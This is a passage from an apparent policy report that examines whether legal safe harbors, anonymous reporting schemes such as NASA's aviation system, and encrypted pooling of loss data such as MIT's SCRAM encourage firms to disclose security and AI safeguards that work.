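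Other assessments of the law are more favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by Congress's audit office, concludes that policies and actions under the Act "positively contributed" to sharing. It adds that before the Act, organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information. This is a fair point about the tools, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the department was already building AIS under other legal powers before the Act passed. AIS might have appeared without the legal protection, though nobody can say how many firms would have used it.

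### Ten years of protected defenses

The official totals don't show how many defensive measures AIS carried in any year, because the inspectors general report them in one figure with the indicators. The law has protected descriptions of defenses for a decade, but the published accounts don't show whether firms supplied many or few. The public feeds that Jin and colleagues studied suggest a small number, but those feeds aren't a sample of AIS.

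The Act also required federal agencies to develop procedures for sharing best practices. When the inspectors general asked which cybersecurity best practices the agency had identified or exchanged, officials cited a guide to writing good STIX entries, which gives advice on recording threat information rather than on security practices.

Agencies did share some defensive knowledge outside AIS, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers the seven federal bodies with duties under the Act. The Department of Energy worked with an association of utility regulators on basic security standards for small private utilities. The Department of Justice shared methods for detecting large phishing campaigns, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published guides and briefed companies. In these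 examples the knowledge came from the government, which has no commercial rivals and employs people to write such material.

As far as anyone can measure, firms with legal protection have shared far more information about attacks than about defenses. This doesn't show that the protection failed, because firms might have shared even less about defenses without it, and the information about attacks has some value to others. But the record is a reason to doubt that a similar law for AI would, by itself, lead firms to disclose safeguards that work. Firms will probably share web addresses rather than procedures if web addresses are easy to send and nobody has the job of writing up procedures.

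Firms may also find it easier to disclose what attackers do than what they do themselves. Unlike a malicious address, which describes the thief, a defensive measure describes Larkfield's own practices and can show a careful reader what Larkfield doesn't check. Legal protection removes part of that risk, but rivals and thieves would still want the information.

### Six weeks without the law

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress didn't restore it until November 12. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* explained that banks had lost the protection from antitrust and liability claims that had covered their exchanges of threat data. The lapse created a natural experiment, a change in one condition that researchers didn't arrange. If the law made firms willing to share, they should have shared less during those six weeks and more once it returned.

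No agency or industry body appears to have published monthly figures that would show whether sharing fell when the Act expired, and the inspectors general's counts end in 2024. The best available evidence is the judgement of Michael Daniel, who told Roll Call about a year after the first expiry that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act lacked a long-term renewal. Many people had expected a sharp effect. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act companies might be less willing to share, and that the market for providing security services to other companies might even collapse.

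Daniel is well placed to notice a change, but he speaks for companies that had already joined an information-sharing group. His answer is more credible because he favours renewing the law, and a dramatic story would have helped his case. But he was describing a whole year in which the Act was mostly in force, so his remark is weak evidence about the six weeks.

Even good figures would be hard to interpret. A government shutdown began on the day the Act expired, so a fall in sharing might only reflect the absence of federal staff. If sharing did not fall, that would be ambiguous too, because the Act still covered information that the government had obtained before it expired, and firms had reason to expect its return. A Senate bill introduced during the shutdown would have retroactively protected sharing during the gap, so a lawyer could reasonably have told a client to keep sharing for a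 few weeks.

A researcher could deal with some of these problems by comparing firms the lapse affected with firms it didn't. Suppose the American members of an international exchange sent 1,000 items a day before the lapse and 800 during it, while its European members, who depend much less on the Act, went from 500 to 450. American sharing fell by 20 percent and European sharing by 10 percent, so the lapse might account for about 10 percentage points of the American decline. The exchanges hold the records needed for this comparison and could release the totals without naming members.

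The Act has depended on short extensions ever since. The first ran to January 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill later moved the Act's expiration from the end of September to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also limits government pressure on social media companies. In November, three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Late that month, it was still due to expire on December 11.

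These repeated deadlines may do more damage than the original gap. Daniel thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. This makes sense, because a firm that already shares has signed its agreements and trained its staff. A firm that hasn't begun must first persuade its lawyer, who can point out that the protection may disappear before the paperwork is finished. Most firms that might share AI safeguards haven't begun, so a protection of uncertain length would probably do less for them than for experienced members of a security exchange.

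### A council without the old protection

A second test is under way in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security used to run a council, CIPAC, in which officials discussed threats with operators such as hospitals and power companies. The department dismantled it in 2025, and its successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), was set up in 2026.

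Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the old council gave participants liability protection, so executives could discuss incidents as a group without worrying about antitrust claims or regulators. The document establishing ANCHOR-CI omits this protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said industry leaders had relied on it to talk candidly and strategically about vulnerabilities.

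Conversations of this kind are closer to sharing practices than anything in an automated feed is. An executive who explains how an attacker got in will usually also explain what the company changed. The 2015 Act may cover some of that if it counts as a threat indicator or a defensive measure, but an executive can't easily check each sentence against a statutory definition while talking, so a general protection for the meeting is much easier to rely on.

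It is too early to know whether members will say less in the new council. A better measure than attendance would be how often members describe their own incidents and defenses, compared with the old council's meetings, because a company can send someone to every meeting only to listen. If they do so less often, the change in protection would be one plausible reason, though the 15 months without a council may also have weakened members' trust in one another.

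### What passes in closed groups

Suppose Larkfield joins an ISAC for wholesalers. After the next false invoice, its software uploads the thief's email address and bank account number. On the monthly call, a clerk mentions that she always rings the number in last year's contract, and 20 other wholesalers start doing the same. Her remark is far more useful than both uploaded entries, but a researcher who counted the entries in the feed would find two indicators and no remedies.

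Real ISACs appear to share knowledge of this sort. Health-ISAC's website lists a benchmarking report on security chiefs, a playbook on risks from human behaviour, and material on managing the suppliers of advanced AI in health care, alongside threat news. Weiss's complaint about the lost protection would also make little sense if executives had exchanged only web addresses.

ISACs also make the official participant counts harder to interpret. An ISAC can belong to AIS on behalf of its members, and the Congressional Research Service describes companies that share information among themselves and let a similar body pass it to the government. One participant may therefore represent hundreds of firms, or have replaced several that used to connect directly. The fall from 304 participants to 105 could overstate how many organizations lost their connection to the exchange, although the inspectors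 attributed the fall to a lack of recruiting.

None of this shows that closed groups share working safeguards well. Their members may listen more than they share, as the vendors in Galloway and colleagues' experiment mostly did. Mermoud and colleagues' study of a Swiss ISAC produced good data on why members shared information, but not on whether sharing made anyone safer. Closed groups also keep their knowledge from outside firms, and a small wholesaler may have neither the time nor the money to join.

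An ISAC could learn a good deal about its own value with little effort. It could keep one count of the defensive measures that members describe and another of the indicators their software sends. A year later, it could ask how many other members had adopted each measure and whether they still used it. The planned AI-ISAC could start these counts at its first meeting, when there are no earlier totals that anyone might want to defend.

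## Whether legal safe harbors lead firms to disclose more

The term "safe harbor" covers several different legal protections, and only some of them give a firm a reason to tell others which safeguards work. The best studies, which concern financial disclosure, suggest that companies say more when a law protects particular statements, but sometimes say less when the general threat of lawsuits falls. In 1998 Congress protected statements about fixes and test results for the year 2000 computer bug. Officials credited that law with useful exchanges between firms, though nobody seems to have counted them.

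### Four protections with one name

Immunity for sharing information, like that in the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, protects a firm from claims based on what it tells others, but not from claims over a safeguard's failure.

A privilege keeps certain material out of court. With one, Larkfield could send an analysis of its test results to an approved body, and a supplier's lawyer couldn't demand it. Because a privilege usually depends on keeping the material confidential, it encourages firms to speak frankly within a closed group but discourages them from publishing.

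Some laws instead give a firm a defense if it adopted recognized safeguards before something went wrong. If Larkfield had done so and a thief still got a payment, it would escape some or all of its liability. It would get the same protection no matter how many wholesalers it had explained its safeguards to.

Leniency for self-reporting reduces the penalty when a firm confesses to breaking a rule. Larkfield would benefit only if it had broken a rule, so leniency gives it no reason to report a safeguard that works.

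Immunity for sharing is therefore the closest legal match for sharing practices, and a privilege can help within a closed group, but neither makes sharing profitable. In the Larkfield ledger, publishing was still a net loss with all the liability risk removed, because rivals would copy the rule.

### Company forecasts after the 1995 reform

In the early 1990s, companies often complained that shareholders sued them whenever an optimistic forecast proved wrong. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects statements about the future. De la Parra explains that, to qualify, a company must identify these statements as forward-looking and warn clearly that they are uncertain.

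*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical firms before and after the reform. Afterwards, more firms issued forecasts of sales or earnings, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was largest among the firms most likely to face a lawsuit, as would be expected if the law had caused it. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, so the firms don't seem to have used their new protection to mislead investors.

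An earlier version of the study, described in an announcement by Buell (1998), covered 547 firms, which issued 1,178 forecasts in 1994 and 1996, or about one per firm per year. Most of the increase came from good news about the distant future and bad news about the near future. Computer and software firms in particular also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges for expected sales. This is encouraging for disclosure of safeguards, because a nervous legal department is likely to remove exact figures first.

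The reform applied to the whole country at once, which left no unaffected firms to compare against. Technology companies were attracting more investors by 1996 and might have issued more forecasts anyway. Comparing firms with high and low lawsuit risk helps only partly, since a fast-growing company may both face a higher risk of lawsuits and have more to announce. The Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 1997 that the law had little effect on disclosure.

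### When the threat of a lawsuit makes firms talk

Later studies used better comparisons, and their results conflict. In 1999 a federal appeals court made it harder for shareholders to sue companies in California and eight other western states. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes how Joel Houston and three colleagues studied the ruling's effect by matching 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. Before the ruling, both groups issued forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5.

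Less legal risk had apparently led to less disclosure. When the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts again. This reversal makes an unrelated trend in California a less likely explanation. Houston and colleagues also found fewer forecasts from Nevada companies after the state reduced their legal risk in 2001.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, found the opposite for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began to require shareholders to ask the board's permission first, which boards usually refuse. One estimate is that this reduced derivative suits by a third. Because the states acted in different years, Bourveau and colleagues could compare companies already under the new rule with companies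 that weren't. Companies under the rule issued more forecasts and voluntary filings, and they disclosed more bad news as well as good.

Robinson, Skinner and Wang offer a way to reconcile such findings. Fear of being sued for hiding something leads managers to disclose more, while fear of being sued for saying something wrong leads them to disclose less. A change in the law can affect both fears, and its overall effect depends on which was stronger. This distinction doesn't fully explain every finding. Bourveau and colleagues think part of their result arose because shareholders who had lost a way to discipline managers demanded more information.

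For AI safeguards, the two fears apply to different kinds of disclosure. Someone might sue Larkfield if it announces that its approval rule works and the claim proves false, but a lawsuit for failing to announce it is unlikely. Protecting such announcements should therefore make it easier for firms to share practices without removing any pressure to share. A firm that hides a theft, however, may face a lawsuit for hiding it, so a law that reduced liability across the board could remove one of the better reasons to report incidents. Lawmakers would do better to protect what a firm says and leave it liable for harm and concealment.

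Making protection conditional on warnings can also fill disclosures with caveats. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) studied the warnings that companies attach to their forecasts to qualify for protection under the 1995 law. Companies added warnings when their legal risk rose but did not remove them when it fell. If an AI law required warnings, caveats could similarly accumulate in descriptions of safeguards until readers struggled to find the useful information. But the study also found that companies at greater risk updated their warnings more and made them more readable, so the warnings were not all copied text.

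The more serious objection is that such a law might protect fraud. *Do the Merits Matter More?* (Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson, 2007) found a significant link between the accounting measures it examined and the outcomes of shareholder lawsuits after the reform, but not before, and concluded that the law had helped to discourage frivolous suits. This is some reassurance, although it doesn't show how many justified suits shareholders never brought.

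### Factories that turn themselves in

Environmental regulators have long offered leniency for self-reporting. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced part of the fine when a company finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Many states added immunity or a privilege for environmental audits, the internal checks that often uncover violations.

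*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the federal programme if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found a similar pattern for hazardous waste, where frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. Leniency seems to encourage disclosure most when a firm expects somebody to find the problem anyway.

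Leniency might also let careless firms escape scrutiny. Stafford found that facilities that reported their own violations faced fewer inspections afterwards, and that those with poor records benefited most. A company could therefore report a minor violation to keep inspectors away from a worse one. However, Toffel and Short later found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that regulators were right, on average, to inspect them less.

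The EPA's main protection against abuse is requiring a company to fix the problem and take steps to prevent another. An AI law could require the same, but even if the regulator heard how a firm fixed its problem, other firms would learn little unless somebody published the fix.

### A privilege for hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a legal privilege for the analyses and recommendations that hospitals send to an approved outside body, called a patient safety organization, to learn from mistakes and near misses. A patient's lawyer usually can't obtain this material. Ordinary medical records remain available to the patient, even if the hospital includes them in its report.

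A similar law for AI would let investigators write down the kind of recommendations that lawyers have often kept unwritten since the Capital One ruling. A patient safety organization can also compare hospitals and tell its members what worked.

The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2019 that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those hospitals found the work valuable, and 80 percent said the feedback had helped prevent later harm. These are the hospitals' own opinions, and the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were safer.

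The privilege isn't the only reason hospitals participate either, since federal rules for health plans on the public insurance exchanges require larger hospitals in those plans to work with such a body or take comparable steps. The legal protection also has gaps. In 2017 Florida's supreme court decided that it didn't cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep. An AI developer would face the same problem if it had to report an incident to California and wanted to analyze it privately.

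### The year 2000 precedent

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Firms needed to know which products would fail, which repairs worked and how to test them. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Willemssen, 2000), testimony from Congress's audit office, summarizes the findings of the President's council on the problem. Companies worried that they would be liable for anything they said about a product's readiness or their tests. Legal concerns also kept them from discussing their own preparations, which may have led business partners to assume the worst.

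According to the economists' argument, that assumption should have forced every well-prepared company to disclose its results. But publishing even good test results was risky, because the company might be sued if a computer later failed.

The U.S. Congress's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) limited companies' liability for statements about test plans, test results, problems and solutions. Anyone suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the statement was important, and that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless about the truth. If the company also put the statement in writing and labelled it as a readiness disclosure, an opponent in a private lawsuit generally couldn't use that document to prove that what it said was true.

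Several other provisions dealt with obstacles that an AI law would also face. Competitors could exchange information to prevent failures without breaking antitrust law, as long as they didn't fix prices, divide up markets or organize a boycott. A company could repeat another company's statement if it said it had not verified the contents. Federal agencies could collect confidential survey answers, which nobody could use in a civil lawsuit without the company's permission. Congress kept trade secret protection in place, so companies could still keep a valuable method to themselves.

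In February 1999, four months after the law took effect, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reported that, with few exceptions, companies were still disclosing little about their readiness. They most often cited fear of lawsuits and of losing competitive advantage. Many industry surveys remained hidden from the public and even from the committee. Four months may have been too short for legal departments to change their advice.

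Later accounts are more favourable. Willemssen reports that the council believed the law led to more disclosure about readiness and about experience with particular products and fixes. Several large telecommunications companies offered to share information with smaller ones that contacted them. Leaders of the electric power industry held regional conferences for local distributors to discuss solutions, testing procedures and problems with the chips built into equipment. Both efforts shared practices with small firms that had no research staff.

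The confidential surveys also seem to have produced some honest answers. John Koskinen, who chaired the council, testified that promising confidentiality made candour much more likely. In *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (International Information Programs, 1999), he pointed out that some companies had admitted to being behind their industry's goals. He argued that if firms had simply been giving themselves good marks, all of them would have claimed to be ready long before.

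*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that by February 2000 nearly every business with a website linked to a statement about its Y2K readiness. It quotes a computer industry spokesman who said that latecomers had avoided mistakes and saved work by learning from others. But the committee thought the full extent of the failures would probably never be known, because companies had no incentive to report them publicly. Companies thus became more willing to discuss their preparations than their failures.

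None of this evidence separates the law's effect from other pressures to disclose in 1999. The deadline was approaching, customers were demanding answers, and regulators were pressing listed companies and stockbrokers to disclose their readiness. Congressman James Moran said that information flowed "much more freely" after the law passed (House Committee on Government Reform, *H.R. 4246, The Cyber Security Information Act of 2000*, 2001), but he was promoting a similar bill for cybersecurity at the time. No one appears to have published a count of readiness disclosures before and after October 1998, or a comparison with a country that had no such law.

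The problem was also unusually suited to sharing. Every firm faced the same deadline, and a power company gained little by keeping secret a repair that would be worthless to its rivals a year later. The company also depended on telephone companies and suppliers that had to make their own repairs. An AI safeguard, by contrast, may give its owner a lead for years. The precedent therefore supports the ledger's prediction that legal protection works best for safeguards of modest commercial value. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer would reveal a classifier that wins it customers.

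### Who pays if the statement is wrong

A company that relies on another's mistaken advice may lose money and have nobody to sue. If Larkfield announces too confidently that calling suppliers stops nearly all false invoices, another wholesaler may abandon a better safeguard and then pay a false invoice. Soon after the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act passed, Burton asked in *The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* whether the law would have unintended consequences.

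The 1998 law limited this danger in several ways. It didn't protect statements sellers made to consumers while advertising a product. Companies selling year 2000 repairs had to warn buyers that the law might reduce their rights. A readiness statement didn't normally change an existing contract or warranty, and a judge could lift the bar on using a disclosure as evidence if the company had acted in bad faith. According to EDUCAUSE's *Congress passes Year 2000 Legislation*, this bar didn't apply to lawsuits by government agencies or to criminal cases.

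Above all, the law protected statements but did not excuse failures. Suppose a similar law covered AI safeguards and Larkfield published a labelled report that its clerks had stopped 184 of 200 false invoices. A supplier's lawyer couldn't use the report to prove that the clerks had missed 16, but could probably still demand the security contractor's original records and argue that Larkfield had been careless. The supplier would lose very little, and other wholesalers would get the figures.

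### Defenses for adopting recognized safeguards

Since 2018, several US states have offered legal protection to firms with good computer security. If customers sue a company after a data breach, Ohio's law gives it a defense against claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures, provided it had written and followed a security program based on a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, Iowa in 2023 and Texas in 2025. The Connecticut and Texas laws are narrower. Both protect companies only from punitive damages, and the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

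A 2021 federal amendment applies a similar idea to health data. When regulators decide on a fine or audit, they must consider whether the organization had recognized security practices in place for the previous 12 months. An organization whose records show this may pay a smaller fine or face a shorter audit.

These laws give firms a reason to adopt safeguards and keep evidence of them, which could reduce the number of firms that have never measured anything. They don't require a firm to tell other firms what it learned. They could even discourage experiments, since Larkfield's habit of calling the number in last year's contract isn't in any framework and wouldn't earn it protection. But the people who write the frameworks need to know what works, so a firm that wants its own method recognized has some reason to describe it to them.

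There seems to be no published study comparing security, breaches or disclosure in Ohio with those in similar states without such a law. Researchers could do one, because states passed these laws in different years, as they did with laws on derivative suits. They would need to measure actual security as well as written programmes, since a company can buy a template and change nothing else.

That is the main risk of these defenses, and Ohio's requirement that a firm comply with its programme only partly addresses it. A stronger rule would require recent test results and proof that the firm had repaired the weaknesses it found, and would limit the defense to the kind of losses the safeguard was meant to prevent. Each condition makes the defense more expensive to claim, so a law for small firms might accept a simple test, such as the contractor's 200 false invoices.

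### What AI laws already offer

State AI laws have mostly copied the defense for recognized safeguards. The Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans certain harmful uses of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through feedback or testing, including deliberate attacks on its system. It also has a defense if it finds the violation in an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, had a similar defense for companies that found and corrected their violations.

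These provisions reward companies for looking for faults, which addresses their fear that a test will only create evidence against them. But a company can test its system, correct the fault and claim the defense without telling other companies what it found.

A 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots comes closer to rewarding disclosure. To claim the law's defense, a supplier must write a policy on safe use, follow it and file it with the state's consumer protection agency. It must also keep records of its efforts to make the chatbot accurate and safe. The agency can then compare suppliers' policies to learn which precautions are common, but it would also need test results to learn which ones work.

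### Proposals for protected disclosure

Recent proposals for AI safe harbors mainly protect outsiders who examine the systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. It seeks to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for a harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends safe harbors for outside evaluators, as a way to learn more than developers choose to publish.

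Such protection would help a researcher who fears a developer will sue over an unwelcome finding more than it would help a developer that fears lawsuits from its own customers. Even a favourable audit shows how often a safeguard fails, and the customers' lawyers could use that figure. Protecting audit results as Congress protected readiness disclosures would address that fear, and the audit would also make it harder to use the protection for empty claims.

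*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers what disclosure people need to estimate AI risks. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, it calls for "transparent and tiered disclosure", independent evaluation, and institutions that keep risk estimates up to date. Tiers control who receives a test result, but a law would still be needed to settle whether a recipient could use it in court.

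The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. It would give a developer immunity from many lawsuits over errors if the developer published documents explaining how its model performs, where it fails and what instructions shape its behaviour. The developer could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to explain why it withheld them.

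This immunity is a much stronger reward than protection for a statement, but it has a greater downside. A patient harmed by a model's error might have no claim against the developer, even if the developer could easily have prevented the error. The bill excludes reckless and deliberate misconduct, but developers would often escape liability for ordinary carelessness. In return, the developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the model fails. If it kept quiet about a weakness for longer, it could lose its immunity for the harm that followed.

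## Anonymous reporting and pooled data

A law can protect a firm from lawsuits over what it discloses, but not from bad press or theft. Anonymity reduces all three threats, though the firm also gives up credit for what it reports. A firm can send a report to an intermediary that removes identifying details, or combine its figures with those of other firms and release only the total. Aviation has used the first method for fifty years, and computer security has several examples of the second. Both methods collect information that firms and their staff would otherwise keep private, but they mostly record which safeguards firms have or which failed, and rarely which worked.

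### How pilots report their mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme the following year.

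The FAA soon asked NASA to receive the reports. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a report form with the reporter's name and address on a strip at the top. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter for clarification. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof of submission, deletes its own copy of the details on it, and eventually destroys the original report. The fuller reports go into a public database without names. The database gives the month of each event but not the day, to make the flight harder to identify.

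In return, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation the person reports, provided the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violations in the previous five years and must send the report within ten days.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received more than two million reports, and NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organizations that could act on them, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction. These examples show that reports lead to repairs, but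 they don't show how many accidents the repairs prevented.

NASA has had trouble keeping up with the volume of reports. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director at the time said its funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report, but only 20 percent received full processing, which included contacting the person who filed the report and adding a summary to the public database.

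Like other leniency for self-reporting, this immunity gives nobody a reason to report a safeguard that worked. Still, a pilot who describes a near miss often explains how the crew recovered, and NASA prints extracts in a monthly newsletter as lessons for others. An AI scheme could ask every reporter what stopped the problem from getting worse. It could also accept reports from individuals, as NASA does, so that a useful report wouldn't need approval from company lawyers. Employees would then need protection from their confidentiality agreements, which California's SB 53 provides only for warnings.

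### Near misses that nobody acted on

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, then looked at earlier encounters between helicopters and airliners there. It counted 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024 in which the two aircraft came within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

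The FAA already held such data, and the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the agency could have used it at any time to see there was a problem. The data came from several sources, including flight records and voluntary reports, so the collision wasn't a failure of NASA's system in particular. But that system has a similar weakness, because NASA can alert an airport or the FAA but cannot order either to change anything.

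An AI scheme could collect thousands of excellent reports and still have the same problem. It would help if the scheme named the organization that has to answer each alert and published either the answer or the fact that none came. NASA's briefing reprints some of the answers NASA receives, which is how outsiders know about the painted X.

### Counting which practices firms use

The closest existing model for sharing practices is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a recurring study of how firms make their software secure. It began in 2008 with nine firms, and the edition published in early 2025 covered 121. Black Duck, which sells software security products and services, now runs it.

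Assessors interview a firm's security staff and record which of more than 120 activities the firm carries out, such as hiring outsiders to attack its software. The firm receives a scorecard and can compare it with the averages. The public report gives the number of firms that carry out each activity. It names many participants, with their permission, but doesn't reveal each firm's scores.

BSIMM collects information about firms' everyday practices without waiting for an incident. Because outsiders do the scoring, the results should also be more consistent than answers to a questionnaire. But BSIMM records only whether a firm carries out an activity. If 64 of 100 wholesalers had a clerk approve payments to new accounts, Larkfield would learn that its rule was common, but not whether it stopped thefts. Some of the 64 might have adopted the rule only because an auditor asked for it.

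A standard list of activities also leaves out detail. An assessor might give the same mark for "verifies new accounts by telephone" to a firm that calls the number on the invoice and a firm that calls the number in last year's contract. The people who run BSIMM have added activities as they found firms doing new things, so an unusual practice can get onto the list, but only if someone notices it during an interview.

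### Adding up losses that nobody can see

To learn whether safeguards work, firms also have to pool data on their failures, which is far more sensitive. SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lets firms calculate joint figures without showing anyone their own.

Suppose Larkfield and two other wholesalers want to know how many thefts they suffered because a clerk skipped a call. Larkfield had 3, the second firm 5 and the third 1. Each adds a large secret number to its answer before sending it to a central server:

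| | True answer | Secret number | Sent to server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 3 | 417 | 420 |
| Second firm | 5 | 268 | 273 |
| Third firm | 1 | 905 | 906 |
| **Total** | **9** | **1,590** | **1,599** |

The server receives only the last column. The firms' software then adds up the secret numbers without revealing any one of them, and subtracts the total from 1,599 to get 9.

This is a simplified version of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that remain encrypted. In SCRAM, encryption keys replace the secret numbers. Every participant has to use its key before anyone can read the result, as Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains. The article adds that many firms were interested in the first run but wanted to see its results before contributing.

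The first run pooled 50 incidents from a few very large companies. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports seven companies, while a later paper from the project reports six. Three kinds of failure had each cost more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malicious software, letting attackers communicate through network ports that should have been closed, and handling system logs badly. Yet every company had reported that it blocked unauthorized ports. A study that measured only adoption would have recorded this safeguard as in place at every company, even though its failures were among the most expensive.

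Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, reported a later run with 25 large firms from one sector. Each firm rated how fully it had adopted 22 controls, the usual word for safeguards in computer security. It also listed every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000, and named up to five controls that had failed. There were only four incidents, with total losses of $580,000. The yearly rate was therefore

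4 ÷ (25 firms × 2.5 years) = 0.064 incidents per firm.

Losses averaged $145,000 per incident, and the expected loss was $9,280 per firm per year. The firms attributed $325,000 of the losses to poor evaluation of employees' security skills, but only $15,000 to missing or weak multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

Four incidents are far too few to rank 22 controls. Seventeen controls had no losses attributed to them, either because they worked or because no attacker tested them. The method also divides each loss equally among the controls a firm blames. If Larkfield blamed its $48,000 theft on a skipped call and poor staff training, each would be assigned $24,000, even if the call alone would have prevented the theft.

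Reynolds and colleagues forecast that a firm with much weaker defenses than its peers would lose over five times the average each year. The forecast may be right, but it depends heavily on an assumption that the pooled data did not establish. Encryption hid which firm had suffered which loss, so the researchers could not check whether the largest losses fell on the weakest firms. They assumed this was the case, placed the largest loss at 30 percent below average security and a small one at 15 percent above, and drew a curve through the points.

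*Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to 83 municipalities. It recommended that governments start with security education, incident response and the least secure towns. Some of the simpler figures are useful without a model. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that towns rated their own backups at 84 out of 100 but their incident response plans at 21. A town could use that comparison to decide what to fix next, provided the ratings were honest.

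Encryption also hides errors. Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022), in *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*, note that in the early SCRAM work one firm formatted its data wrongly and staff had to type in the figures by hand. They propose collecting the data automatically from software that firms already use to record threats. That would reduce typing errors but would not help with safeguards such as telephone calls, which no software records.

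### What a total can give away

In the wholesalers' example, Larkfield can subtract its own 3 thefts from the total of 9 and learn that the other two had 6 between them. If the other two share their numbers with each other, they can tell that Larkfield had 3. Encryption protects the calculation, but people can still work out information about each other from the result.

The 25-firm study had this problem too. It published the total loss and the number of firms in each loss range. Reynolds and colleagues themselves used these figures to estimate that one firm had lost about $450,000. A participant that had suffered one of the other incidents could have made a better estimate by subtracting its own loss from the total.

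In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty demonstrated the problem more formally by treating the published totals as constraints and searching for individual answers that could satisfy them. This revealed sensitive information about particular participants. Pence (2022), in *Beyond Cryptography*, had already looked for a way to protect simple counts when there are few contributors. The usual protection is to add random errors to the results, but Pence noted that SCRAM could tolerate little of this. With so few incidents, even a small error could change which safeguard looked worst.

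### What insurers can match

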